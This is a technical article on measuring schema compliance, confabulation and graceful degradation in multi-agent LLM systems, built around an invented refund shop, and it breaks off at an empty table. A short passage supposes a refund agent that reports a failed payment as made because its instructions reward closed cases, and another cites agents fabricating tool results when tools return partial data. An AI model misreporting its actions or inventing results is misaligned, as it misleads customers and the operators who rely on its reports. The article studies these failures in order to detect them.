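# Measuring schema compliance and confabulation in production LLM agents, and testing how they degrade

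## Agent systems, their roles and the three measurements

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that can choose and carry out steps toward a goal by calling other software. Where a chatbot would answer a question with text, an agent may query a customer database, read the result, decide on the next step and issue a payment. According to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), such systems differ from chatbots because they reason over several steps, keep internal state between interactions, and act on an external environment. Besides faulty code and false statements, these traits make failures possible in orchestration (how a system coordinates its agents), in the changing state, and in the feedback from the environment.

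Many companies divide the work among several agents, which pass structured data to one another. The operator of such a system needs to measure schema compliance (how often each agent's output fits the format its consumer requires), confabulation (how often an agent states something its evidence does not support) and degradation (whether the whole system fails safely when a tool, model, message or input goes wrong). The vocabulary for these measurements comes from separate fields, and some words have more than one meaning.

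### Roles, tool calls and traces

An agent role is the job one agent has in a system, with its own instructions, tools and output format. A single model can fill every role, because the instructions and tools distinguish one role from another. *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (Chen and Bibi, 2026) describes a small example from a startup's hackathon entry, in which a research agent gathers a prospective client's revenue and background, and a drafting agent turns the findings into a priced proposal.

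Agents use other software through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model generates a short structured request, such as the tool name `get_order` with the argument `A-1047`. Ordinary program code reads the request, looks up the order in a database and adds the result to the model's input for its next output. The model never accesses the database directly, and nothing in this arrangement stops it from generating text that looks like a result when no query ran.

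A trace is the time-ordered record of one run, with every model call, tool call and message between agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* illustrates what a trace can hold. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, and a span is one timed operation within a trace. The conventions, which have the status "Development", distinguish invoking an agent from executing a tool and include fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation, the type of output requested and the reason the model stopped generating.

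The field for the model's input messages is opt-in, so a team that keeps the defaults can count calls and errors but may have no evidence to check a statement against. The error type field is mandatory only when an operation ends in an error, so it stays empty when a query returns half a record with a success status.

### A refund system with five roles

This section uses the example of an invented online shop that refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. Five agent roles handle the requests. A coordinating program, which is ordinary code with no language model, checks each output and passes it on.

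| Role | Receives | Must output | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The customer's message | A request category and the order number | Planner |
| Planner | The router's output and the refund rules | An ordered list of steps, each assigned to a role | Coordinating program |
| Record-lookup agent | An order number | Lookup status, amount paid, delivery date | Refund agent, reply writer |
| Refund agent | The plan and the order record | A decision, an amount and a payment reference | Reply writer, the shop's accounts |
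| Reply writer | The customer's message, the record and the refund decision | A message and an outcome code | Customer, ticket system |

On 25 November a customer writes that the kettle in order A-1047 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The router labels the message a refund request and extracts the order number. The planner lists the steps. The record-lookup agent calls `get_order` and receives a record showing 84.00 euros paid and delivery on 18 November. The request came seven days after delivery, within the thirty-day refund window, so the refund agent calls `issue_refund` for 84.00 euros and receives a payment reference. The reply writer then confirms the refund to the customer.

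Only the refund agent can move money. Its mistakes are the expensive ones, though many of them will have started in another role.

### What a schema checks

JSON is a plain-text format for data, made up of named fields and their values. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits an output must satisfy, and developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a language for this purpose that is itself written in JSON. The record-lookup agent could have this one:

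```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":     { "type": "string" },
    "status":       { "enum": ["found", "not_found", "unavailable"] },
    "amount_paid":  { "type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0 },
    "delivered_on": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "status", "amount_paid", "delivered_on"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`properties` describes each field, `enum` lists the only values a field may take, `required` names the fields that must be there, and the last line forbids any others. A validator, a small program that compares an output with a schema, passes this one:

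```json
{ "order_id": "A-1047", "status": "found",
  "amount_paid": 84.00, "delivered_on": "2026-11-18" }
```

It rejects the following output on two counts, because the amount is text where the schema requires a number or null, and the delivery date is missing:

```json
{ "order_id": "A-1047", "status": "found",
  "amount_paid": "84 euros" }
```

A role's schema compliance rate is the share of its expected outputs that pass the schema check. Some systems raise this rate with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating text that would break the schema.

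Chen and Bibi call their schemas "contracts between agents" and compare them to the contracts between services in conventional software. The contract guarantees only that the fields the next agent needs are present and have the right type. Their drafting agent's schema accepts any number as the total price, so a proposal priced at one dollar would pass.

The refund schema allows `null` values and the status `unavailable` because an agent with no amount to report could otherwise satisfy the schema only by making up an amount.

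### Confabulation

Making one up is confabulation, a word with a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2024 generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1) defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The profile also counts outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, and outputs that contradict earlier statements in the same context. It gives "hallucination" and "fabrication" as the colloquial names, and notes that some commenters object that both words attribute human characteristics to software.

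*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" much more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling of words. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The paper distinguishes confabulations from three other sources of false output: consistent errors learned from bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. These have different mechanisms, and Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group them together.

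That is a good argument if the aim is to build a detector for one mechanism, but neither sense quite fits auditing a system of agents. Suppose `get_order` returns a record with the amount cut off, and the lookup agent fills in the usual price of a kettle. If it does so on every run, the answer is stable and so falls outside the narrow sense, even though no record supports it. NIST's wording depends mainly on whether the content is false. An auditor with a trace often cannot tell that, but can see what evidence the agent had.

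The more practical definition of confabulation is therefore content stated as fact that the agent's evidence does not support, including invented tool results. An invented amount counts even if it happens to be right, because the next one may be wrong. If the agent accurately copies a wrong database entry, the customer receives a false figure, but the error is in the data and is not confabulation.

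Ordinary error is a mistake in handling evidence that the agent has. For example, the router files a damage complaint under delivery questions, or the planner leaves out a step. Some cases are borderline. If the lookup agent reports 48.00 where the record has 84.00, the amount is unsupported and counts as confabulation under the definition above, but a reviewer with the trace can see that the agent probably miscopied it.

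Deliberate deception differs from confabulation in how the false statement comes about. The refund agent might record a failed payment in its reasoning log, then report the payment as made because its instructions reward closed cases. The sentence "the refund has been paid" would look the same if the agent had only filled a gap in its information. Comparing the statement with the evidence would flag both cases, but concluding that the agent was deceptive requires something more, such as that log entry or a pattern of false statements that serve the same end.

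NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how models are designed, because they predict likely text and likely text can be false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* points to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged abstention. Either account suggests that confabulation is a serious risk when a tool breaks, because the agent still has a question to answer but lacks the information it needs.

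### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms used in dependability engineering, the study of systems that people must be able to rely on. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

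Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because the failure of one component is a fault for the component that depends on it. In the refund system, an overloaded database sends a record without its amount. This is a failure of the database and an external fault for the lookup agent. The lookup agent fills in 79.00, so the system now contains an error. When the refund agent pays that amount, the shop's service to the customer fails. If the refund agent had compared the figure with the original payment and stopped, the error would have stayed inside the system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same kind of spread, in which a hallucination becomes an incorrect tool call and then influences later steps.

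Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that come with a warning signal from those that do not. For tools, this means that a signalled fault returns an error message, while an unsignalled fault looks like success but returns unusable or wrong data. In their 2004 taxonomy, a "silent failure" means that a component delivers nothing at all, but in work on agents it means a run that goes wrong without alerting any person or component that could act on it. Such a run may produce plenty of fluent text. The opposite is an honest failure, in which the run does not complete the task and reports that accurately.

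The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard for systems and software engineering (2017) calls a system fail-safe if it automatically puts itself in a safe operating mode when something fails, like a traffic light that reverts to blinking red in all directions. The refund system would be fail-safe if it held the payment and passed the case to a person when something failed. The standard calls partial operation "fail soft", and its example is a traffic light that keeps alternating between red and green after the yellow lamp has failed.

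Software engineers more often speak of graceful degradation. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* describes a system under high load that continues to function, "possibly with reduced performance or accuracy". Reduced accuracy may be tolerable in search results but not in a statement about a customer's refund, so the definition needs a further condition for agents. A system of agents degrades gracefully if it loses function in proportion to the fault and stays safe and truthful about what it has lost. If only the payment tool is down, the shop can still find the order, confirm that the kettle qualifies and tell the customer that the refund has not been sent yet.

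*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a real example of such behaviour. The paper describes fault experiments on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent with a map task lost access to its search tool, it reported that it was "currently unable to query the nearby-search tool" and offered other approaches.

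### One request, measured three ways

Order A-1047 shows that none of the three measurements can replace another. When the lookup agent outputs `"amount_paid": 79.00` with no amount in the record, it has invented the figure, but the validator counts the output as fully compliant because 79.00 is a number and not below zero. When the agent outputs `"84 euros"`, the validator rejects an amount that the record fully supports. A high compliance rate is therefore not evidence of a low confabulation rate.

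Both numbers can look excellent for months without measuring how an agent behaves when a tool fails. If `get_order` works every day, the lookup agent never has to report a missing amount, so the logs contain no record of what it would do. Benchmarks often have the same gap. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) observes that they typically test whether an agent reaches its goal in a working environment, and it cites earlier studies in which models tended to trust wrong tool outputs that carried no error signal.

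*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) shows how large the hidden problem can be. The study gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with eight tools, including a real file system and a database, and injected nine types of fault. When access was denied outright, agents mostly failed honestly. When faults returned partial data, agents fabricated in up to 38% of cases. The type of fault affected how an agent failed more than the choice of model did. A shop that tests its lookup agent only against a database that refuses access could therefore miss fabrication that truncated records might trigger in production.

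A degradation test measures more than how often an agent confabulates under faulty conditions. Suppose `issue_refund` pays the customer, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The refund agent sees a timeout, calls the tool again and receives a payment reference. Its output fits the schema. The reply writer tells the customer that the shop has refunded 84.00 euros, which the trace supports, but the shop has paid the refund twice, for a total of 168.00 euros.

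## How an agent's output is held to a schema

The validator in the refund system rejects `"84 euros"` only after the lookup agent has generated it. A developer can also apply the schema earlier, by putting it in the agent's instructions or by blocking invalid text while the model generates. These methods fail in different ways and leave different records in the log, so a compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which ones the role uses.

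### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the schema into the instructions and ask for JSON that fits it, but nothing forces the model to comply. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models with schemas that only the prompt enforces, has separate categories for prose before the JSON and for JSON inside Markdown, the markup that chat interfaces use to display code. Either can break a parser even if every field is right. The study also cites a 2026 finding by Liu and Meng that rewording a prompt without changing its content can make a model reply in conversational prose, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. A compliance rate measured with this method therefore applies only to the prompt wording tested.

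How often the output is valid also depends heavily on the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, with a short instruction and two examples. Its output was valid for 90% of a set of function-call schemas, but only 13% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

*DisasterBench* (2026), a test of planning, relies by design on the prompt alone to enforce its output format, and it marks a plan wrong if it does not parse. An operator who copies that rule gets a score that combines planning errors with formatting errors.

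JSON mode, which OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes as more basic than Structured Outputs, goes further than a prompt by ensuring that the output parses as JSON. It doesn't constrain the fields, so `{"order": "A-1047"}` would satisfy it but be useless to the refund agent.

### Masking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding makes most format errors impossible. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the surrounding software converts the scores to probabilities and samples one token. Constrained decoding intervenes between the scoring and the sampling:

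1. An engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about which text may follow which.
2. At each step, the engine works out from the text so far which tokens could continue a valid output.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.
4. The software samples from the tokens that remain, adds the result to the text and repeats.

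If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{m_t\,p(t)}{\sum_u m_u\,p(u)}$$

Suppose the lookup agent has generated `"amount_paid": ` and the schema allows a number or null. With invented probabilities and only four candidate tokens, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Before the mask | Allowed | After the mask |
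|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (would open `"84 euros"`) | 0.55 | no | 0 |
| `84` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `null` | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| `about` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The mask forces the agent to give a number or null for the amount, which would otherwise be invalid 60% of the time.

The same arithmetic can make an invented value more likely. If the record arrives without an amount, the model might assign a probability of 0.70 to a quotation mark that would open `"unknown"`, 0.20 to `79` and 0.10 to `null`. The mask removes the quotation mark, and the probability of the invented `79` rises to about 0.67. If the schema didn't allow `null`, it would rise to 1. OpenAI warns of this effect for inputs unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return when the input does not fit the task.

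### Checking afterwards

A validator checks the output once it is complete. If the validator rejects it, the coordinating program can repair it or ask the model again. A typical repair strips the Markdown around the JSON or turns `"84.00"` into `84.00`. For a retry, the program sends the model the validation errors, for example that `amount_paid` must be a number or null and that `delivered_on` is missing. After a fixed number of attempts, the program stops and passes the case to a person.

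Repairs should change only the form of an output. Code that filled in a missing delivery date would invent evidence, just as an agent might. The trace should include every raw attempt, because retries and repairs raise the final compliance rate above the first-attempt rate. The check on a tool call has to come before the tool runs, because otherwise `issue_refund` could pay a malformed amount before the error is found.

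### What gets past a provider's guarantee

Large providers now offer constrained decoding as a setting. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide promises "always valid" output but lists several exceptions. Google's *Structured output* guide and the *Structured outputs* page from Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, also list limits.

| Exception | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | Anthropic: a successful request (status 200) with `stop_reason: "refusal"`. OpenAI: a refusal field or item. |
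| The output reaches the token limit | JSON that may stop partway. Anthropic: `stop_reason: "max_tokens"`. OpenAI: status `incomplete` with reason `max_output_tokens`, or `finish_reason: "length"`, depending on the interface. |
| The schema uses an unsupported keyword | Anthropic: error 400 and no output. OpenAI: an error in strict mode. Databricks: no enforcement of size keywords such as `maxLength`, so possibly a normal response that breaks the limit. |
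| The schema is too complex | Anthropic: error 400, or a timeout after 180 seconds of compiling. Google: possible rejection of very large or deeply nested schemas. |
| Two features conflict | Anthropic: error 400 if a request combines citations with an output schema. |
| A listed value comes back with different capitals | Anthropic: a normal response with no error. |

Refusals and truncated outputs both come with a success status, so a dashboard that counts only failed requests would miss them. The trace has to include the stop reason for them to be detected.

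The lookup agent's schema causes an error with Anthropic because it contains `"minimum": 0`, a keyword that OpenAI and Google support for numbers but Anthropic does not. The developer can remove the minimum from the copy sent to Anthropic, as long as the shop's own validator still checks it. An agent with many tools could also exceed a provider's complexity limits, even if each schema looks simple. Anthropic allows 16 parameters with more than one type across all the strict schemas in a request, and the lookup schema uses two of them for its nullable fields.

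Some exceptions produce no error. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, if a developer leaves out the `strict` setting for a tool, the Responses API tries to convert the schema to strict mode. If it cannot, it falls back to best effort, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the returned tool definition. Strict mode also switches off when a fine-tuned model calls several functions in one turn. With Anthropic's capitalisation exception, a router category defined as "Refund request" might come back as "Refund Request", and a coordinating program that compares exact strings would then find no route for the customer.

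Bugs may also corrupt the output. In 2026, users on OpenAI's developer forum reported stray text inside string values and JSON that was output twice in a row. These individual complaints don't show how often either problem occurs. An ordinary parser would reject the repeated JSON, but stray text inside a string could pass the schema.

### Final answers and tool arguments

The refund agent calls `issue_refund` with arguments, then outputs a final answer containing a decision, an amount and a payment reference for the reply writer. Providers enforce the schemas for these separately. Anthropic offers "strict tool use" for the arguments and "JSON outputs" for the final answer, and the grammar that constrains the answer does not apply to tool calls.

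The refund agent needs both an output schema and strict arguments. With only an output schema, it could send the payment tool `"84"` as text and still finish with a valid record. If only the arguments were strict, it could pay the customer correctly but then describe the payment in a paragraph that the accounts software cannot read.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guide guarantees that arguments match the tool's schema and that the tool name exists, so a booking tool receives `2` and not `"two"`. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the values are correct, so an agent can still pass the wrong order number. OpenAI recommends that developers not have the model fill in values their code already knows. In its example, `submit_refund()` takes no order number because the program supplies it. In the refund system, the coordinating program has the order number from the router and could supply it the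 same way, so the refund agent could not miscopy it.

### When an output schema stops tool calls

On some systems, an agent fails when both kinds of structure are turned on. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that a production agent stopped using its tools once they added an output schema. They then tested GPT-5.4-mini and six open-weight models: four from the Qwen family, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super. The task was to analyse a trade inquiry using a web search and a knowledge base. The output schema required four fields: the buyer's background, the product analysis, recommendations and key findings.

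With tools and no schema, every model called a tool in every run. With both tools and a schema, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still called one in every run. With the schema alone, schema compliance was 100% except for one Qwen model on one of two serving frameworks, where it was 80%. Schemas with one to three fields had the same effect as schemas with more than twenty. Neither an API setting that requires a tool call nor fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples helped.

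Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, a program for serving models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag whose first character is `<`. Valid JSON for this schema has to begin with `{`, so the mask blocks the tag and the model can't call a tool. The paper overstates this by claiming that `<` can never occur in valid JSON. It can appear inside a string, but there it would be text in a field and not a tool call. The paper also treats identical results on a second framework, vLLM, as evidence that the framework is not responsible. Both frameworks used the same masking engine, XGrammar, so the comparison doesn't rule out the engine as the cause.

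The outputs still passed the schema, even though GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists and one Qwen model filled the background field with "Simulated Web Search Results". A lookup agent with this fault could score 100% on schema compliance without ever opening an order record.

The remedy is to use two passes. In the first, the model calls tools without an output schema. In the second, it receives the results and generates the final answer under the schema, without access to tools. This restored tool use to 100% with full schema compliance, but required an extra model call and more input tokens.

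Hosted frontier models probably do not share this exact fault. Anthropic says its grammar does not apply to tool calls and documents the two features working together. Google allows the combination only for its Gemini 3 series, as a preview. But the direct evidence comes from one small OpenAI model, tested on one prompt with five runs per condition. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% bound). The fault depends on how the provider applies the mask, and hosting alone does not prevent it, since two of the affected Qwen models ran in the cloud.

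An operator can test for the problem in an afternoon. Run the role on tasks that need a tool, with and without the output schema, and record the share of runs with at least one tool call. Li and colleagues define the suppression rate as

$$SR = 1 - \frac{\text{share of runs with a tool call, schema on}}{\text{share of runs with a tool call, schema off}}$$

A healthy role scores about 0. The six open-weight models scored 1.

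### How many real schemas the engines support

The benchmark by Geng and colleagues contains 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, including public code repositories, Kubernetes configuration files and the *Washington Post*'s content system. The experiments excluded GitHub schemas with fewer than 10 fields as too easy and those with more than 500 as too hard. Declared coverage is the share of schemas an engine accepts without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which its output in the experiment was valid. The benchmark's compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It describes an engine across many schemas, whereas a role's compliance rate covers many outputs under one schema.

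| Method (accepted / valid) | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100% / 90% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 90% / 86% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 91% / 79% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 30% / 29% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model and the others ran with Llama-3.2-1B, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The last column still shows how a compliance figure can mislead, because OpenAI's 100% compliance on the largest schemas covers only the 9% that its engine accepted.

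Engines can also accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it lets invalid output through. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one. However, Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, while XGrammar did so in three. An operator probably prefers a compile error to invalid output, because the error appears before the system goes live.

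The hosted figures are from January 2025 and are out of date. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced wider schema support that November. More recently, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) measured 98.8% compliance for GPT-5.6 over 2,761 calls, three of which fell back to plain JSON mode. The test had strict mode off, so the roughly 33 invalid outputs do not contradict OpenAI's guarantee. The same paper corrects an earlier schema rejection rate of 62%, which had counted rate-limited calls as rejections. Anyone who logs rejected calls without the reason could make the same mistake.

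*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) finds that nearly all models can now produce valid JSON, but even the best model got only 83.0% of the values right on text.

### Whether to constrain or to retry

Refusals and truncated outputs get past constrained decoding, so a careful developer needs a validator anyway, and the validator is arguably enough. It supports the whole of JSON Schema, works with any model and cannot block a tool call. It also preserves evidence. If the lookup agent answers `"unknown"`, the failed check shows that the agent had no amount, whereas a mask might have turned that answer into 79. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case of a mask distorting a correct answer, in which a model about to write 89,000 cannot use the comma, continues with another zero and produces 890000.

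Defenders of constrained decoding can argue that retries work poorly when a model fails often. *XGrammar-2* (2026) measured tool calls from Llama models with and without its engine. With the engine, the 70-billion-parameter model's share of calls with valid arguments rose from 52% to 100% and its function-calling accuracy from 46% to 86%, mostly because malformed calls disappeared. A 3-billion-parameter model with the engine beat the 70-billion-parameter model without it. The paper says that valid arguments follow "by construction". That is hard to reconcile with the 38 under-constrained categories, because the new engine keeps the old one's constraint rules. The guarantee probably holds for ordinary function signatures but not for every schema.

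Masking doesn't have to be slow, either. On function-call schemas, the Guidance engine needed a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 without constraints and 30.3 with the Outlines engine. Guidance saves time by skipping ahead wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. Studies disagree on whether constraints distort answers; Geng and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy with constraints on three reasoning tasks.

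The case for masking is strongest with small open-weight models and weakest with frontier models, which get the format right almost every time, so that an occasional retry is a minor burden. Anthropic overstates what strict mode does when it claims that the mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls, since its own documentation lists exceptions. Google tells developers to validate the values in any case. For `issue_refund`, where a malformed argument could cost money, the shop has good reason to use both strict arguments from the provider and a check against the full original schema before the payment goes out.

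## Computing the compliance rate for each role

A validator gives a verdict on one output. To turn the verdicts into a compliance rate for each role, an operator has to know which role produced the output, which version of the schema applied, and whether it was a first attempt or a retry. The procedure from log to number has five steps:

1. Tag every model call with the role, schema version, model and attempt number.
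2. Store the output exactly as the model generated it, before any repair.
3. Validate the stored output against that schema version, outside the software framework that runs the agent.
4. For each role, count the outputs due and the valid ones among them.
5. Report the rate with the counts behind it and an interval for the uncertainty.

### Tagging each call

The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has standard names for the tags that record the role, model, tool and result of a check, but not for the schema version or attempt number.

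| Needed for the rate | OpenTelemetry attribute |
|---|---|
| Role | `gen_ai.agent.name` |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Result of the check | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
| Schema version | none |
| Attempt number | none |

The closest thing to a schema field is `gen_ai.output.type`, which can record that the caller asked for JSON but not which schema applied, so the shop has to add two attributes of its own. It should also log both the model name requested and the name of the model that responded. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* points out that a request for `gpt-4o` may go to a dated version such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. If the compliance rate changes overnight, a change in that version may be the only visible cause.

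The validator's verdict fits into an event named `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines for any evaluation of a model's output. For the lookup agent's `"84 euros"`, the event could look like this, with the shop's own attributes at the end:

```json
{
  "event_name": "gen_ai.evaluation.result",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "schema_compliance",
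  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.label": "fail",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 0,
  "gen_ai.evaluation.explanation": "amount_paid is text; delivered_on is missing",
  "gen_ai.response.id": "resp-5521",
  "shop.schema.version": "order-record-3",
  "shop.attempt": 1
}
```

The event's standard attributes do not include the agent's name, so an analyst has to get the role from the event's span or match the event to its span by response ID. Copying the role onto the event when the validator runs is simpler.

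All of these names are provisional. Holloran (2026) reports in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, a developer's guide from 4 December, that OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, where everything still has the status "Development". The project has already replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a query that used the old name would have stopped finding new data. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their tracing software. Greptime dates the evaluation event to version 1.38, but older tracing software keeps the conventions of version 1.36 or earlier by default, so a shop may have to emit the event itself.

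The conventions call for a single span to cover a whole model call, including automatic retries, so the span accurately measures how long the caller waited. But if the framework also retries schema violations within that span, the trace shows one successful call and omits the failed first attempt. The shop should log each attempt separately, with its number.

Model outputs, like inputs, are an opt-in attribute, and without them nobody can recheck a verdict. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the full text elsewhere, under its own access rules, and putting only a reference on the span. Providers are also making traces easier to collect. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic had added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform in a public beta. The shop would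 still have to add its schema version and attempt number.

Many tracing systems store only a sample of traces, which doesn't bias the compliance rate if the sample is random. But if a system stores every failed run and only a tenth of the others, a role with 394 valid outputs out of 400 will appear to have about 39 out of 45, or 87%.

### Checking outside the framework

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* that a second check is necessary even though agent frameworks have their own validators, because a framework's "success" may mean only that an API call completed. They compare six Python implementations of the same business tasks, and their benchmark independently validates the output each one returns. The log records separately whether the framework accepted the output and whether the output passed the benchmark's schema.

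A framework can also change an output before anyone counts it. Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, by default converts the text `"84.00"` to the number 84.0 if the field calls for a number. The converted value passes the refund schema, even though the model's original text does not. If the log contains only the converted object, rechecking it will not reveal the mismatch. Shapiro and colleagues therefore accept a parsed object that software has written back out as JSON in place of the raw response only if the log labels it as such.

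The recheck must validate each output against the schema version in force when the agent produced it. If the shop adds a required `currency` field on 15 November and then validates the whole month against the new schema, every output from the first half of the month will fail.

### Which outputs count

The compliance rate is a share of the outputs *due*, so a missing output lowers it. An output is due from a role whenever the coordinating program invokes that role. This settles most cases:

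| What happened | Due | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| The output passes the schema | yes | yes |
| The output breaks the schema | yes | no |
| The model refuses in prose | yes | no |
| The output stops at the token limit and does not parse | yes | no |
| The model call times out, or the provider rejects it | yes | no |
| The tool is down and the lookup agent returns `unavailable` | yes | yes |
| An earlier role failed and the program never invoked this one | no | – |

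Refusals count as failures only because the consumer cannot read them. If the schema includes a way to decline a task, such as `unavailable` for the lookup agent, an output that uses it is valid.

Timeouts are the most debatable entry because the network causes them and they reveal nothing about how well the model follows a schema. A comparison of two models' formatting should therefore leave them out. But whatever the cause, a timeout leaves the refund agent without the order record it needs. Shapiro and colleagues keep failed calls in what they call the "intention-to-run denominator", much as a clinical trial keeps patients who stop taking the drug. This is the better default for a production system, provided the log records a reason for each failure.

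In one month, the shop's refund agent is due to produce 400 outputs, and 394 are valid on the first attempt, so its compliance rate is 394/400, or 98.5%. Of the six failures, three break the schema, one is a refusal, one stops at the token limit and one times out. If the shop excluded the last three because they have no complete output, it would report 394/397, or 99.2%, and its failure rate would appear to be about half as high.

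Tool calls need a separate count because their arguments have their own schema. It is often unclear how many calls an agent should have made, since the agent decides whether to call a tool. An agent that has stopped using its tools produces no invalid arguments, so the report should include the number of calls alongside the share that were valid.

### First attempts, final results and fields

Let $N$ be the number of outputs due from a role, $V_1$ the number that are valid at the first attempt, and $V_F$ the number that are valid after all permitted repairs and retries. Then

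$$\text{first-attempt compliance} = \frac{V_1}{N} \qquad \text{final compliance} = \frac{V_F}{N}$$

First-attempt compliance measures how well the model, its prompt and any constrained decoding work before retries, while final compliance measures the output that the next role receives. A role with 90% first-attempt compliance and 99.9% final compliance works, but the shop pays for an extra call in one case out of ten and depends heavily on its retry code.

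Shapiro and colleagues use nearly the same two formulas, but treat exactly one call to the provider as a first-attempt success. That works for their tasks but would fail for the refund agent, which calls the model once to request the payment and again to write its answer. For roles with tools, the shop has to count attempts at the output rather than model calls.

How much a retry helps depends on whether failures recur. If a share $f$ of first attempts fails, and a share $r$ of those cases fails again on the retry, then

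$$\text{final failure rate} = f \times r$$

With $f$ = 3% and independent failures, the retry also fails 3% of the time, so the final failure rate is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%. If half of the retries fail, the final failure rate is 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5%, almost seventeen times as high. Independence is a poor assumption because most of the input stays the same on a retry. For example, an order with 200 items that exceeds the token limit will probably exceed it again.

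Shapiro and colleagues found an extreme case in a small test that ran 25 cases through each of six implementations, with and without retries. Three implementations had failures, and 80%, 80% and 60% of their outputs were valid whether or not retries were used. Retries raised their average number of calls per case from 1.0 to 1.6, 1.6 and 2.2, which is what would happen if each of the 20 failed cases used three retries and failed every time. The failures therefore came from the case or the software, and more retries would only have added calls.

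An operator can measure $r$ directly as the share of second attempts that fail. For the refund agent, one retry fixes four of the six failures, so $r$ is one third and final compliance is 398/400, or 99.5%. The other two cases go to a person.

Field-level compliance shows where the failures are, and is the number of required fields that are present and valid divided by the number of required fields in all outputs due. The output with `"84 euros"` and no delivery date has two valid fields out of four, so it scores 50% at the field level but counts as a failure as a whole. An output that doesn't parse has no valid fields. A forbidden extra field makes the output invalid without affecting any required field, so the shop should count extra fields separately.

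The field-level rate is a poor headline figure because it makes the role look more compliant than it is. If the lookup agent has 20 failures in 2,000 outputs, each with one bad field, then 7,980 of 8,000 fields comply, or 99.75%, compared with 99.0% of whole outputs. Computing a separate rate for each field is more useful. If 18 of the 20 failures are in `amount_paid`, the developer knows which line of the instructions to rewrite.

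### From five roles to one request

The figures below cover first attempts across the whole refund system in the same month. The refund agent has fewer outputs due because most customers only want to know where their parcel is. In the other four roles, one retry fixed every failure.

| Role | Due | Valid first time | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
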